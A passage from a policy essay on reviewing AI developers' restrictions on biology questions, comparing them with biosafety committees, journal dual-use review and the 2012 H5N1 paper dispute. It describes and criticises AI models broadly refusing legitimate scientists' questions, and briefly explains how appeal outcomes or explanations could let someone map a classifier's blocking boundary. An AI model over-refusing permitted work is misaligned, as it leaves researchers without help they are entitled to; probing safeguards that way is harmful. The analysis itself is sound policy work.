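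The models refused more requests to criticise governments with restrictive speech laws. They were also more likely to advise users to support governments with permissive speech laws, and more likely to advise them against protesting restrictive ones. The Board reported that these differences in advice were statistically significant. Carozza described the pattern as "censorship by proxy" across borders.

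Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not identify the cause. A developer might have instructed its model to respect local laws, or the model might have learned the caution from its training data. Some refusals might have been intended to protect users, since protesting is more dangerous under some governments. The Board could see the answers but not the developers' instructions or training records.

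In its study, the Board recommended that AI companies disclose and explain government requests that affect their models' answers, at any stage from training to public use. It also called on them to publish policies on how they respond when governments demand restrictions that conflict with human rights law. As Engadget noted, the Board has no formal means of influencing these companies' policies, so they can ignore the study without giving a reason.

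## Institutional biosafety committees as a model

Meta's Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made, but in US biology, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has to approve certain experiments before they start. An IBC is a group of scientists, safety specialists and community members that checks whether researchers at its own university, hospital or company can do an experiment safely. IBC members judge work with pathogens and toxins, so they have some of the expertise that a reviewer of AI biology restrictions would need.

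### How an IBC works

The system dates from the 1970s, when scientists learned to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976 and largely left institutions to apply them. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering instead, but major scientific organisations rallied to defeat his bill.

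The NIH Guidelines (NIH, 2024) set out the current rules for work with DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made artificially, and with organisms that contain it. The scientist first finds the organism's risk group, which usually suggests a containment level (a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features).

| Risk group | Effect on healthy adults | Usual containment |
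|---|---|---|
| 1 | No known disease | Level 1 |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious; prevention or treatment often available | Level 2 |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available | Level 3 |
| 4 | Serious or lethal disease likely; prevention or treatment not usually available | Level 4 |

The final containment level can be higher or lower than the risk group suggests, depending on what the scientist plans to do. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process".

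The amount of review also depends on the experiment. Some work is exempt. For other low-risk work, the scientist files a registration document when the work starts, and the IBC reviews it afterwards. Riskier work needs the IBC's approval first. A few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, also need NIH's approval. If a scientist wants to make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, NIH must also give the public at least 15 days to comment.

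An IBC has at least five members. Two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members cannot help approve a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The institution sets up the committee and sends NIH a list of the committee's members every year.

NIH enforces these rules through its funding. An institution that takes NIH money for this type of research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, including projects funded by others. If a laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding for such research across the institution, or require its own approval for each project. Because one careless laboratory could cost others their grants, the institution has a reason to support its IBC.

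The IBC's clearest power is to withhold approval, without which the scientist cannot begin. It also reviews continuing work periodically. When someone reports a violation, the institution must act, generally through the IBC. The Guidelines do not provide an appeal for a scientist whose IBC rejects a project, but the scientist can revise the plan or ask NIH to rule on particular questions, such as whether a lower containment level would be enough.

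### One experiment from proposal to approval

Suppose a virologist at a US university wants to put one gene from a highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu virus into a milder laboratory strain to study how the immune system responds.

1. She fills in the registration document. It states where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequence is, which organism will receive it, whether she will try to make the gene produce its protein, and what containment she will use.
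2. The committee's chair gives the proposal to members who know the field. Zach Adelman, who chaired the IBC at Virginia Tech, told Undark that proposals ran to 50 to 100 pages, and that he sent them to someone at another institution when nobody on campus had the right experience.
3. The members set the containment level. For a flu virus with a minority of its genes from H5N1, the default is an enhanced form of level 3. She asks for level 2, which would be cheaper. The IBC can agree only if its own risk assessment supports this and the new virus has an exclusion from the federal controls on dangerous pathogens. It should look for evidence from at least two animal models that the virus grows less well and causes milder disease than its H5N1 parent. NIH can put the members in touch with influenza experts.
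4. The members also assess her laboratory, procedures and training.
5. She has data only from mice, so the IBC approves the experiment at enhanced level 3. She must return to the committee if she changes the plan, and report any significant accident within 30 days.

The IBC decided what precautions would make the experiment safe enough, not whether it was worth doing. The virologist also learned what further evidence might persuade the members to relax those precautions. A scientist whose question is blocked by an AI model isn't told what precautions would make an answer acceptable or what evidence might change the decision.

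### The separate review for misuse

IBCs mainly try to prevent accidents, while dual-use review is meant to identify research whose results someone could deliberately use to cause harm. The US government introduced a policy on dual-use review in 2012, soon after a national biosecurity board's dispute over two H5N1 papers, and a Federal Register (2014) notice extended the review to research institutions. A project can pass one review and fail the other. For example, a laboratory might safely contain a new virus whose published genome would help an attacker. AI developers' hazard criteria also concern misuse, so dual-use review is closer to them in subject, although IBCs have a much longer record.

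The rules for dual-use research have changed repeatedly. A new federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

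The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Even then, flagged projects had to stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and set up a new review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Anthropic also presented its broad biology block as a temporary measure while it improved the classifier. The federal pause suggests that a temporary restriction needs an expiry date, or at least a date on which someone must justify extending it.

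U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates a further category for research that could turn into it. The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or changing which species it infects. An outcome counts only if the research could also seriously harm society. The H5N1 virologist might fall into the further category, because the new gene could change which animals the virus infects. If so, she would need more than her IBC's approval:

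- She states in writing whether her research falls within the definitions.
- She and an institutional review entity, a group of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, assess the risks and benefits and plan precautions. The university may include IBC members and local residents.
- A single national body reviews the assessment, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
- The agency that would fund the research decides.

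The national body partly reverses an earlier move away from national review. In 2018 NIH proposed ending its national advisory committee's review of experiments that transfer genes into people. The advocacy group Third World Network (2020) later complained that, with limited exceptions, no national body reviewed proposed experiments.

NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new reviews as "independent, top-down assessments". The national body is less independent of the government than of the virologist and her university. Funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and a funding agency can reject its recommendation. The policy does not provide for an appeal.

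The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill introduced before the order, offers a more independent design. It would create a separate agency with a nine-member board that includes five scientists from outside government. The president would appoint the members but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to report those reasons to Congress. The trustees of Meta's Oversight Board have no comparable protection from removal.

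The 2026 policy also gives institutions more reason to be too strict than too lenient. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that research is not dangerous, but nobody has to check how often scientists abandon harmless work because a reviewer was too cautious. AI developers face a similar imbalance, and a committee that only looked for missed dangers would make it worse.

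The policy sets no rules for developers on which biology questions their models should answer. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House chose to convene a group to monitor AI and biology rather than ban the use of AI. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous organism that came out of such research.

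### How well IBCs have performed

In 2004 Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked 390 IBCs for their meeting minutes. NIH required institutions to provide these on request, but many universities declined, and some did not seem to have a working committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its IBC ever meeting. A Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees rated fewer than 5% as providing adequate public oversight, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

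Hammond was a campaigner, and his requests tested openness rather than safety. A committee can review experiments carefully and still keep poor records. According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost on an advocacy site, NIH's biotechnology office investigated his complaints, said that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, and sent IBCs two memoranda to clarify what it expected. The office's explanation is only partly reassuring, because a university that misread the rule about minutes could have misread the rules about experiments too.

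Later surveys found problems with the reviews themselves. Researchers questioned hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and Undark reports that many respondents were violating NIH requirements by failing to train their members or by approving research without the full committee's input. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the IBC. Committees that did not respond may have been worse. In *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a CISAC talk at Stanford University, the speaker used data from hundreds of institutions to argue that the system needed an overhaul.

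NIH has sometimes intervened. Around 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's IBC was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman said that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". NIH's undated *rDNA Compliance Reminder* told institutions that the agency would make site visits in the coming year. But an NIH official told Undark in 2022 that the agency did not audit IBCs, because auditing was not its role as a funder. NIH's threat to withdraw funding is serious, but a weak committee may go unnoticed for years.

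Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has served on the IBC at Rutgers University for 20 years, thinks his own committee works well but that the system has a conflict of interest because each institution judges research it wants to carry out. He would prefer oversight by an independent federal agency. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replies that few institutions would tolerate a weak committee because it exposes them to too much trouble. The surveys support Ebright more, at least for the period up to 2010.

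*The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national benchmarking survey, attributes vast differences between IBCs to the size, scope and needs of their institutions. In late 2021, Undark asked eight institutions around New York for minutes of their IBC meetings. None had supplied them six weeks later, but four eventually did and invited the reporter to a meeting. The three meetings the reporter observed involved real scrutiny. At Columbia University, for example, a community member with experience of clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from mixing.

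Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to post IBC minutes online. Outsiders can now check more easily whether a committee meets and what it approves. They may learn less about its reasoning, because minutes can be brief and institutions may redact sensitive details.

Some institutions hire a company, such as WCG, to run their IBC. These companies mostly serve clinical trials. NIH requires an IBC's approval for each site that gives patients experimental gene therapy, and a clinic with one such trial has little reason to maintain its own committee. Outside reviewers may find it easier than colleagues do to criticise a scientist. Adelman, for example, was still seeking tenure when he had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. But a commercial committee depends on fees from the institutions it reviews.

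Boston has added a more independent committee, convened by the city's public health commission, which must approve all research in the two highest containment levels. A Boston University official told Undark that the local rules slow research down and do not necessarily make it safer. Her university runs the laboratory that prompted those rules, so it has an interest in lighter review. But nobody has shown that she is wrong, and none of the surveys measured how many accidents IBCs prevent. The evidence shows that local committees can examine research seriously, but that some will not unless someone outside checks.

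### What carries over to AI models

A university sets up its own IBC, just as Anthropic or OpenAI could set up its own committee, but the IBC applies rules the university did not write, and the university risks losing funding if it ignores them. A developer's committee would apply criteria that the developer wrote and could change, and no funder would penalize the developer for overruling it. NIH encourages companies that receive none of its money to set up IBCs voluntarily. Those IBCs have as little outside enforcement as a developer's committee would, but they still apply outside rules.

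The biosafety rules also show that hazard criteria can be public. NIH publishes lists of organisms by risk group. The 2026 policy names its seven outcomes and treats research as potentially dangerous only if experts see more than a trivial chance of one of them. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Scientists can use these criteria to judge whether their work is potentially dangerous, and an attacker learns little from them. AI developers could publish criteria in similar detail while keeping their classifiers' training examples and thresholds secret.

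Reviewing requests one by one would not work. An IBC sees a detailed plan from a named scientist whose laboratory it can inspect, whereas a developer sees millions of short requests, often from people it knows little about. Suppose the developer's classifier blocks 10,000 biology requests a day. Spending two minutes on each would take about 48 reviewers working seven hours a day, and two minutes is too short to find out who is asking and why.

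IBCs keep their workload manageable by sorting experiments into categories, and an AI developer could do the same with topics. The developer could answer clearly harmless questions without a check, as NIH exempts some experiments. For slightly riskier topics, it could answer verified scientists immediately and keep a record for later review, much as an IBC lets some work begin as soon as it is registered. Only answers on the most sensitive topics would need approval in advance.

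A university wants its research to go ahead, so the outside members of its IBC represent neighbours whom an accident might harm. An AI developer has commercial reasons to loosen restrictions but reputational reasons to keep them tight, so its committee would need some outside members to represent blocked scientists and others to represent the public at risk.

### Two ways to use the model

A developer could set up a committee to review its hazard criteria. Like an IBC, the committee could have at least five members, but most would be outside specialists. Staff who built the classifier or worked on the company's own biology projects could answer questions but not vote. The committee would have to approve a new restriction before it took effect, as an IBC does with an experiment. In an emergency, the restriction could take effect first, and the committee would review it within a fixed period.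 The committee would publish minutes with hazardous details removed.

The committee would still lack anything like NIH's power over funding, but large customers could provide some of that leverage. If universities and research agencies bought access only from developers that followed their committee's decisions, a developer that ignored its committee would lose money. These customers could also require the committee to start from outside criteria, such as the government's list of dangerous outcomes. It is uncertain whether research customers buy enough to influence a large developer.

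Alternatively, a developer could loosen safeguards for a scientist whose project has IBC approval. The scientist would submit the approval and a project summary, and the developer would confirm both with the institution's biosafety office, then unblock the topics the project covers until the approval ended. Existing access programmes check the organisation and its general purpose, whereas this approach would rely on experts who had examined the specific project.

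Companies that make DNA to order already often ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin (Carter and Butchello, 2026). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four risk levels for specialised AI tools, such as those that design proteins. At the highest level, anyone who wants to download the full model should have a specific project, and evidence of institutional oversight can help show that the project is legitimate. People who use the same tool through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them, need only a verified identity and a good reason.

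Scientists use Claude and ChatGPT through the companies' servers, so requiring IBC approval for every biology user would be stricter than this framework. But general chatbots can explain laboratory procedures step by step, which may justify more caution for a few topics. Treating IBC approval as one way to qualify would be more sensible than requiring it.

IBC approval is weak evidence about misuse because it shows that reviewers thought a laboratory could handle an organism safely, not that they had checked the scientist's intentions. Undark notes that a federal laboratory worker with access to anthrax bacteria was almost certainly responsible for the 2001 attacks. The new institutional review entities will look more directly at misuse, but only for a narrow range of research. IBCs also vary so much that an AI developer would have to decide which ones to trust. A university might press its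 committee to approve projects quickly so that researchers could get access.

Many biologists have no IBC approval to show. Someone who designs proteins on a computer may never need it, and a scientist planning an experiment may want an AI model's help before writing the proposal. Carter and Butchello also warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

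The table compares how the two designs deal with the main objections to outside review and to the present restrictions.

| Objection | Committee at the developer | Reliance on IBC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers lack expertise | Met if working biologists and biosecurity specialists sit on it | Met for accidents, much less for misuse |
| Review could spread hazardous details | Mostly met, because few vetted people see them | Met, because the IBC never sees the developer's criteria |
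| There are too many requests to review | Met by ruling on categories | Met, because one approval covers a whole project |
| The developer judges itself | Not met without outside rules and enforcement | Partly met: others assess the project, but the developer sets the terms |
| The criteria are too broad | Met if the developer must follow its rulings | Not met, because the criteria stay the same |
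| Access depends on belonging to the right institution | Met where a narrower rule applies to everyone | Not met, and possibly made worse |

IBC approval would work best for scientists with a defined laboratory project on a topic that the developer has good reason to withhold from the general public. It could also help some people who lack an institutional account. The US immunology student on OpenAI's forum could qualify if an approved project named the student as a researcher.

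The virologist in Taiwan would probably gain less. NIH requires research it funds abroad to follow the host country's rules. If there are none, an equivalent committee and a national authority must approve the work. A developer could accept foreign approvals on similar terms, but the virologist might have needed her answer before she had any experiment to submit. She would benefit more from a committee that told the developer to stop blocking questions like hers.

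## Journal review of hazardous papers as a model

An IBC reviews an experiment before it starts. Journal editors review the work when the scientist wants to publish it, and some check whether the paper could help someone cause harm. Their decision resembles an AI developer's more than an IBC's does, because they decide whether to release knowledge rather than whether a laboratory is safe. They have almost never refused a paper on these grounds. In the best-known dispute, over two bird flu papers, a panel of experts advised against full publication and changed its mind a few months later.

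### How editors screen papers

After the anthrax letters of 2001, some US officials and scientists called for vetting of biology research that could help bioterrorists. In February 2003 the editors of Nature, the Journal of Virology and other leading journals set out their own approach in the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, the journal should ask for changes or not publish it. Most of the signatories worked for journals, but one was an official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

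Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government regulation. The editors had promised to weigh harm against benefit, but the microbiologist Stanley Falkow (2003) complained in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* that they had not given the guidance needed to do it.

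The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, has since developed one of the more thorough procedures. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how it works:

1. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins under special US government controls.
2. People also check the manuscript against a set of questions about its potential for misuse.
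3. If either check raises a concern, the journal's editor-in-chief reviews the paper.
4. The editor-in-chief may then consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse.

The keyword search probably flags many harmless papers, since harmless studies of anthrax also mention anthrax. Such a mistake only takes some of an editor's time, because a person reviews each flagged paper. When Fable 5's classifier flags a harmless question, the user doesn't get the answer and nobody reviews the question.

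Other journals rely more on authors. PNAS and Science ask them to flag their own potentially dangerous research and may consult security experts, according to Science Editor, a publication for journal editors.

An editor worried about a paper can publish it anyway, ask for changes, delay it or reject it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains why editors almost always choose to publish in full. Under a US directive from 1985, fundamental research is either free to publish or classified, and classifying work already done in an open laboratory is impractical. Editors therefore usually ask the authors for more information about their safety precautions, and often print an editorial about the value of the research. Publishing part of a paper and sending the rest to approved scientists would require someone to decide who qualifies.

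The author can revise the paper, argue with the editor or submit it elsewhere. Many journals let authors appeal a rejection, but the appeal normally goes back to the journal's own editors, and no outside body can order the journal to publish.

Dual-use review is easy to confuse with two other kinds of review in science. Research-misconduct panels, which universities usually set up, investigate whether a scientist invented data, falsified results or plagiarised. Dual-use review concerns honest work, and a paper may be more dangerous because its results are correct. The Committee on Publication Ethics, a membership organisation for journals and publishers, advises editors and hears complaints that a member failed to follow proper procedures. An author could complain that a journal had ignored its own dual-use policy, but the committee would not decide whether the paper was dangerous or whether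 the journal should have accepted it.

A similar complaints body for AI developers could check whether a company had followed its published procedure, such as answering complaints on time, without needing to see any hazardous material. But it could not help a virologist whose question the company had blocked in accordance with its rules.

### How few papers editors refuse

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the main figures. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM journals after they adopted the 2003 approach, editors sent three, or about one in 5,300, for extra security review. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008. It identified 28 of them, or about one in 2,600, as potentially dual-use and rejected none for that reason.

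Later evidence is similar. Gordon and colleagues note that, as of February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Even the most controversial papers, including studies of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and of horsepox, were eventually published, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

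These numbers show that dual-use review rarely stops a scientist from publishing. They are weaker evidence of how an editor would treat a truly dangerous paper, because so few papers are flagged. Even if Nature's publisher had refused one flagged paper in ten on average, it would have had about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 28.

Dangerous papers may also be more common than the figures indicate, because many editors may not have looked for them. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7% of those had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Few of the 127 editors-in-chief had experience of biosecurity.

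Scientists may also hold back work before an editor sees it. In a 2007 survey that Rappert discusses, nearly one in six respondents said worries about bioterrorism had changed their decisions about research, such as whether to do it or how to communicate it. Only 16% of the people approached completed the survey, and those who worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer. But even if the true rate were much lower, scientists' own caution would affect more research than editors do.

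The refusal figures also exclude changes that editors and authors agree between themselves. In 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because the authors wanted to withhold the sequence until a treatment existed. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. However, *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions when an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details.

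Rappert also argues that the way reviewers assess papers favours publication. They usually assume research will be beneficial but want evidence that it is dangerous, and they have little information about who might misuse it. They also judge one paper at a time, so they can nearly always say it adds little to what others have published.

Anthropic started from the opposite assumption with Fable 5's broad biology block. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a journal prints a fixed text that mainly specialists can use, while a model can explain the text to a novice and answer follow-up questions.

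### The two bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups independently altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted to Nature. NIH had funded both studies. The journals and their reviewers recognised the potential for misuse, and the US government asked the biosecurity board for advice.

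Most of the board's 22 voting members were academic scientists, many of them microbiologists or infectious disease specialists. The roster in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) also includes a retired judge, a retired Air Force general and the head of a national biodefence laboratory. One member edited the Journal of Virology and had signed the 2003 statement. The roster lists representatives of federal agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Defense, separately from the voting members. One of these representatives was Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research.

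The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members later explained, in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013), that they had found the potential harm unusually large and greater than the benefits of full publication. The decision was unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

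NIH announced this advice on 20 December 2011. It was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. Their editors would consider leaving out details only if the government found a way to send those details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. In January, 36 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Scientists with the right knowledge could work out what was missing because the methods were not new. Nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details with only some people. The group preferred full publication on public health grounds, after a delay to explain the research to the public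 and review its safety.

The WHO group's membership may have affected this conclusion. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) lists the two lead researchers, representatives of their US funder, and a member of the biosecurity board among the participants. But the group also heard unpublished data, and its task was narrower than the board's because it only had to find a practical way to handle these two papers.

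Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, adding data and clarifying what they had found. The biosecurity board met again on 29 and 30 March to review the new versions. Its members questioned the authors, heard from flu researchers, health officials, editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's they voted 12 to 6 for publication, after some further scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides:

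| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 in the majority | The 6 in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Do the altered viruses combine severe disease with spread through the air? | They do not appear to | They appear to |
| Could someone soon misuse the paper as written? | Probably not | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Would the details help health officials watch for a pandemic? | They may, and new field data make this more likely | Perhaps later, but they could also distract officials from more important mutations |

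NIH endorsed the recommendations on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May. But the Dutch government said Fouchier needed an export permit to send his paper to Science. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, he at first said he would submit it without one. He later applied, the government granted the permit, and Science published the paper in June.

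### Why the board changed its mind

The members who changed their votes had several reasons, only some of which concerned the danger of the papers. After the authors' clarifications, the majority thought the viruses were less dangerous than the papers' first versions had suggested. New, unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature also made the research look more useful for detecting a pandemic early.

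Other reasons had more to do with the practical problems of withholding information. In December the board had expected the government to find a way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them. By late March officials were still looking for one, so a redacted paper would have kept the details from health officials as well as from attackers. Members also worried that countries where the virus was circulating would think the United States was hiding information they needed, and might cooperate less. The reversal therefore does not prove that the original assessment of the danger was wrong.

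Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted with the minority, thought NIH had steered the board towards publication. In a letter to NIH that leaked in April, he wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce this result, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his main complaints:

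- The experts who discussed whether less skilled people could repeat the experiments did the same type of research themselves, so the board's advice would affect their own work.
- Nobody who worked on the front line of H5N1 surveillance assessed the claim that the details would help.
- The classified briefing was "useless", and ignored the risk that careless scientists would repeat the work without proper precautions.

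Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, so the outlet was connected to one side. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and she said Osterholm's points deserved serious discussion.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had no record of a comment from Osterholm. She also said he had not suggested other experts, although he wrote that he had tried to get some invited. Officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She argued that the board members were themselves impartial experts.

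Outsiders cannot settle most of this dispute, because the meeting was closed and the briefing classified. Patterson's account weakens the claim that the agenda decided the vote, since Osterholm presented some of the missing arguments himself and two-thirds of the members still disagreed with him. But Osterholm had identified a real conflict of interest, because NIH had paid for the research and its staff organised the meeting to judge whether the results were safe to publish. An AI developer that chose the witnesses for a review of its own hazard criteria would have similar influence. An independent chair could choose them instead, after asking both the developer and the affected scientists for names.

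### What the dispute suggests about expert panels

Experts can disagree about a hazard even when they have the same evidence. All 18 voting members at the March meeting had access to the same manuscripts, authors and secret briefing, but they disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper would help an attacker. The board acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Anthropic makes a similar judgement when it says that Fable could give a malicious actor significant uplift, but it has not published a vote or a dissent.

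Written criteria reduce this problem without removing it. Later in 2012, the board proposed four features that could justify limiting how scientists communicate an H5N1 study:

- The altered virus could seriously harm populations of people or animals.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other defences are missing or inadequate.
- Misusing the results would take little extra information, and only skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

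The board added that a study might not need all four features, and that one could sometimes decide the matter. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every feature and still reach different conclusions. An appeals panel for AI restrictions should expect to divide on dual-use topics, so it should publish both sides' reasons and needs a rule for close votes, including which side wins a tie. If the topic carries potentially catastrophic risks, there is a good case for keeping the restriction after a tie but setting an early date to review it.

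The dispute also shows that the people affected can change a panel's mind. Fouchier and Kawaoka knew the board's objections, had the relevant data, and could explain in person what the board had misunderstood. Some of the uncertainty that worried the board came from the papers themselves, and only the authors could clear it up. A virologist whose question is blocked by an AI model has none of these advantages, so a hearing would help her little unless the developer first told her at least the general reason for the block.

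It is harder to say how much influence the affected field should have. Flu researchers understood the experiments best, but restrictions on publication could also damage their careers. The board needed them for the clarifications that changed most members' minds, but a decision made by them would have been easy to dismiss. The biosecurity board's membership was a reasonable compromise, because most of its scientists came from neighbouring fields, and their first vote showed that they did not automatically favour openness. A panel on AI restrictions could follow this example by letting virologists give evidence about a block on virology while immunologists, toxicologists and biosecurity specialists vote.

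Later events do not show which side was right about Fouchier's paper. No one is known to have used it to cause harm, but an attack would have been unlikely in any given year even if the minority had judged the risk correctly.

### One paper or a whole subject

A scientist whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal. Most life-science journals had no written dual-use policy when *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* appeared, so the next editor might not check for misuse. The scientist could also post the paper on a preprint server, a website that publishes manuscripts before peer review. *Preprinting Microbiology* urges these servers to adopt dual-use policies. These alternatives make journal review a weak barrier against misuse, but they also limit the harm when an editor rejects a paper by mistake.

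A blocked user has less freedom than an author whose paper is rejected, because other developers may restrict the same subject. The author also keeps the results and can use them in the next experiment, whereas the user never gets the answer.

An AI restriction also covers more knowledge than a journal review. The biosecurity board spent two days on two manuscripts, while Anthropic's block on virology covers questions from every Fable user, including many that nobody has thought of yet. A developer could reasonably hold a similar meeting for a rule that affects thousands of scientists, since two days is short compared with the months Fable's biology block has lasted. Rappert's criticism of reviewing papers one at a time supports this approach, because he suggests that reviewers examine whole lines of research. For AI models, that would mean asking experts whether to restrict a branch of virology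 at all, and leaving the developer's staff to correct individual mistakes.

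## Giving reasons while keeping hazardous details secret

In 2012 the two bird flu scientists could answer the biosecurity board's objections because they knew what the objections were. A scientist who appeals an AI developer's block would also need to know which rule the developer applied, what evidence supports it, and why her question falls under it. But an attacker could use the same information. If a panel explained that a question must stay blocked because it concerns the step where most people fail, readers would learn which step to work on. If it explained that the classifier reacted to two words appearing together, they would learn to leave one out.

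The outcome of an appeal is less sensitive than the explanation, because anyone can already send a model questions and see which ones it blocks. But a series of outcomes can reveal where blocking begins. If a topic has 1,000 gradations from harmless to dangerous, someone who chooses each question based on the last answer can find the boundary with only ten yes-or-no answers, since ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A panel could guard against this by capping the number of appeals per person, but explanations would still be risky because one careless sentence can reveal too much.

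### Four kinds of secret

How much a panel can explain depends on what the developer wants to hide. The table separates four kinds of secret and suggests who should see each.

| Secret | What it covers | Reviewers | Appellant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous science | Knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm | The details in dispute | Only what she submitted herself | The general subject |
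| Working of the safeguard | Thresholds, training examples, detailed classifier rules | Everything relevant | The general rule | The general rule |
| Threat intelligence | What governments or developers know about people seeking weapons | As much as its owner allows | Whether it affected the ruling | Whether it affected the ruling |
| Commercial information | Costs, customers, unreleased products | Everything relevant, in confidence | Any commercial reason for the block | Any commercial reason for the block |

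The danger of some scientific details justifies withholding them from the public but not from reviewers, who cannot judge whether a detail is dangerous without seeing it. However, reviewers do not need access to a whole collection of dangerous material to rule on one question.

Details of a safeguard become much less useful to an attacker once the developer retrains it. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch. A panel could therefore publish fuller reasons after a retraining, unless those reasons described a weakness that the new version shares.

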